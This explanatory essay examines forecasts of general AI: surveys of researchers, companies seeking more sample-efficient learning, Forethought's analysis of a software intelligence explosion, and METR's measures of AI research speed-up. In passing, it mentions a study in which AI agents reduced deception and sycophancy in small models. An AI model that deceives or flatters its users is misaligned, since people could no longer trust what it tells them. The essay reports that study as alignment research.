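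In October 2025, one sceptic put the chance of general AI within seven years at well below 0.1 per cent. The sceptic's definition was strict, requiring a machine to learn from one example anything a person can learn from one example. The sceptic argued that gains from scaling were slowing and that any better method would take more than seven years to develop from an idea into a finished system. A critic replied that language models had gone from a paper or two in 2018 to passing doctoral exams in about seven years. The sceptic answered that even a lot of progress might not be enough.

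That is fair, but it doesn't justify such extreme confidence. Greenblatt roughly counted one trend-breaking discovery in AI per decade, which implies about a 50 per cent chance of at least one in seven years. Even if existing methods had no chance of leading to general AI in time, such a discovery would need a chance below one in 500 of doing so to keep the overall chance below 0.1 per cent. The sceptic also proposed some tests and was sure that language models would fail them. Models have since passed two of these, playing a video game they had never seen and producing a new theoretical insight.

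### What surveys of researchers can show

In a 2025 survey of 475 people by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the respondents were volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

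The panel asked about current approaches, so the result doesn't show that general AI is far away, though people often cite it as evidence of that. A researcher who expected somebody to discover a better method next year could also have answered "very unlikely". It's also unclear what counts as a current approach. Some respondents might include a model that keeps changing its weights after release, and others might call that something new. Most respondents thought something was missing, but the survey doesn't show what they thought it was or how long they expected it would take to find.

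Surveys that ask for dates can also produce inconsistent forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

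A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060, so it had moved by 13 years in a single year. Opinion surveys are a good record of what researchers believe at a given moment, and it would be informative if a large majority of them were surprised. But surveys are poor evidence about dates, and both of these are too old to reflect the results of 2026. They also didn't ask about learning speed. A more useful question would be how many hours of supervised work an AI will need to reach a trainee's standard in an occupation for which nobody has prepared it.

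### Companies betting on another way to learn

Several well-known researchers have founded companies because they think today's methods won't be enough. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, wants to build an AI like the eager fifteen-year-old he described to Patel, but it has revealed little about how. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes him saying its research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

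As of July 2026, Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in the company after a rare look at its research, and that NVIDIA chips would increase the company's computing power tenfold. Sutskever said the company now had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

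Nvidia's investment is somewhat better evidence than most, because its engineers could judge what they saw. But Nvidia was also winning a customer from Google, whose chips Safe Superintelligence had mainly used. A high valuation also doesn't require much confidence. If the company would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an investor who gave it a 3.2 per cent chance of success would consider $32 billion a fair price. Outsiders may wait a long time for better evidence. FutureSearch gives a 40 per cent chance that the company will have made nothing public by the end of 2028.

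Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, is more open about its ideas. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the founders call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta published their continual backpropagation work in 2024, so other researchers can test it. The method is meant to keep a network able to learn, but teaching it a profession would take much more.

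David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, has founded Ineffable Intelligence. In a 2025 essay, he and Sutton argued that AI systems will come to learn mostly from their own experience rather than from human data. Silver has the most relevant record of these founders because of AlphaGo Zero. His difficulty will be that people gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and a definition of winning, and most jobs have no equivalent.

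### How slow learners might find a faster method

Patel thinks it very unlikely that a system without a child's ability to learn could work out how to give machines that ability. Evolution is a counterexample of sorts, because it produced efficient learners without being one itself, though it took hundreds of millions of years.

Automated researchers would have a big advantage because sample efficiency is easy to measure on a small scale. They can train a network on a fixed 100 million tokens, change the method, and see whether the score improves. Thousands of copies can try different changes at once. The search for a better learning method is therefore partly a "grindable" task, the kind that suits today's models. It is harder to find out whether a method that improves a small network also improves a huge one, since each full-scale test is very expensive.

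Forethought examines whether a lack of data would block this route. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity:** a company needs more of what it already has, such as programming exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** it needs better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solution to a hard problem.
- **Coverage:** it has nothing that shows a particular skill, such as operating the machines in a factory.

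The analysis considers these shortages at three stages. In the first, AI systems become able to do AI research as well as people. Forethought thinks poor coverage in the training data could delay this significantly, because there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material showing how a good researcher decides what to try. If training on one research task doesn't carry over well to others, companies might have to make data for most tasks.

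In the second stage, AIs improve the software they run on, and each improvement makes them better researchers. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. It doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a bigger worry. Companies now improve their data by paying experts or by building exercises from complex software that people have written. Once AIs are better than the experts, they will have nobody to copy and will have to produce better examples by thinking for longer.

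They would also face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer well partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, the next model would at first have only a few papers to learn from, which wouldn't be enough because it would still be a slow learner. AIs would have to write the missing tutorials and examples themselves.

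Forethought expects all this to cause delay, but would be surprised if it made the explosion take more than twice as long. To see why, suppose successive improvements of equal size would take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. However many there are, the total never exceeds 12 months. If the lack of data makes every step take 50 per cent longer, the steps take 9 months, then 4.5, then 2.25, so progress still accelerates and the total stays below 18 months.

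But this works only if the handicap stays about the same. Forethought argues that it will, because every later step also starts without human experts to copy. That means AIs lose the experts' help only once, but making data better than the best in existence could still get harder each time. If the handicap doubled at each step, so that the first took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, every step in the example would take 9 months and there would be no explosion. Forethought also concedes that a lack of computing power, rather than data, could quite plausibly prevent an explosion.

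### The weakest assumptions

In the third stage, AI spreads through the economy. Forethought expects it to learn from as little real-world data as people need, either because researchers find a better training algorithm or a new kind of system, or because models get much better at learning in context or practising on synthetic data. This is the least secure part of the argument. Forethought bases the explosion it describes on past gains in efficiency, meaning the same ability from less computation and data. Much of that gain seems to have come from better data, and Forethought admits it's unclear how much more sample-efficient training has become. The trend may therefore be a reason to expect cheaper models, but not models that learn faster.

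Forethought answers that learning algorithms carry over to new fields far better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robots. This is a good point, but all those cases still needed a lot of data in the new field. Some algorithms also carry over only to similar tasks. EfficientZero did well on fast Atari games but badly where rewards were rare, as they are in many jobs.

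Forethought suggests that researchers develop a method on mathematics and programming, then test whether it can also learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a complicated government IT system from little data. Success would be strong evidence that the method is general, but it wouldn't show that the method works where feedback is slow, as it is in the courts.

The analysis also assumes that businesses will let AI companies learn from their work. Many refuse today, because their private data keeps them ahead of their rivals. Forethought thinks an AI company could offer to pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a separate copy of the model for that business's use only. The second arrangement is easier to imagine, but the copies couldn't pool what they learned. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within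 a year of the explosion. Hospitals, courts and schools face less competition and might take much longer.

### How much of AI research AIs can do

To invent a learning method, a researcher has to choose a promising idea, decide how to measure success, build and test the idea, and judge whether it will work at full scale. AIs are furthest along with building and testing.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest time horizons. Public models now succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of about 167 hours in nine or ten months. These tasks mostly test whether a model can carry out a clearly specified piece of research, such as writing the code for a new training method and making it run fast,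 and they don't test whether the method was worth trying.

An August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, comes closer to invention. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents had to find and improve the methods, but people had already identified each fault and a way to measure it. A search for better sample efficiency in small networks would have the same form, so the result is encouraging for that part of the work.

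AIs are much worse at judging proposals before anyone has tested them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this with 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model chose the proposal that experts preferred in 60 per cent of pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, and none did better than chance.

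Small differences in judgement can compound over repeated choices. Suppose a company has 64 ideas for a learning method, one of them clearly the best, and picks a winner through six rounds of paired comparisons. A judge who is right 77 per cent of the time would pick the best idea about 21 per cent of the time, while one who is right 60 per cent of the time would pick it about 5 per cent of the time. If the company can test all 64, it doesn't need the judge. Poor judgement therefore matters most for full-scale training runs, where the company can run only a few tests. *TASTE* also measures agreement with experts rather than which proposals worked, and experts have been wrong about new methods before.

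Deciding what to measure seems to be difficult for AIs too. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Building a general learner will require a good measure of general learning, and so far people have had to design such measures.

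Even with these weaknesses, AI appears to be speeding up research considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect inside one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If the pace did double, Anthropic would have reached at most 1.5 times its old pace without AI.

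Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

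AI progress could also speed up without producing a better learner. For example, a company could raise its models' scores by having AIs write thousands of new training environments, which would speed up the field-by-field approach. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though there was too little older data to rule it out. One would expect this pattern if AIs were mainly helping companies do more of what already works.

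### Two scenarios for AI's spread across occupations

Suppose there are 800 occupations, each of which requires 50 skills that models lack, and that teaching a model one skill costs $12 million, as in the earlier example of a clerical task. Preparing a model for one occupation would then cost $600 million.

**Each field needs its own data.** AI companies spend $50 billion a year on data, which covers about 83 occupations a year, so they take nearly ten years to cover all 800. They start with well-paid work on computers, and forecasters can tell which work AI will learn next from the data the companies buy. If AIs learn to produce most of the material and the cost per occupation halves every year, the companies cover 83 occupations in the first year, 167 in the second and 333 in the third, and finish early in the fourth. So AI could spread quickly even if it never learned as efficiently as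 people do. But it would still lag in work such as running election campaigns, where companies can't buy more practice, and it would keep struggling with practices specific to one workplace, such as a laboratory's way of preparing slides.

**A general learner needs no purpose-made data.** Until somebody builds one, AI makes little progress in fields without training material, and a forecaster who extrapolates from those fields expects little change. Once it exists, 1,000 people in each of 800 occupations record their work for four months, and copies of the learner study all the occupations at once. A copy sent to a laboratory learns to recognise macrophages from a handful of slides and a few corrections. The remaining delays come from businesses that won't share their data, a shortage of robots, licensing rules, and work whose results take years to appear.

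The same average forecast can describe different outcomes in the two scenarios. Suppose a general learner has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time to master all 800 occupations by 2031, and AI otherwise masters none. The expected number is then 240, but the actual number will be either 0 or 800. In the field-by-field scenario, 240 would mean that companies had worked through the first three years of a list of occupations, and a government could plan retraining for those that came next.
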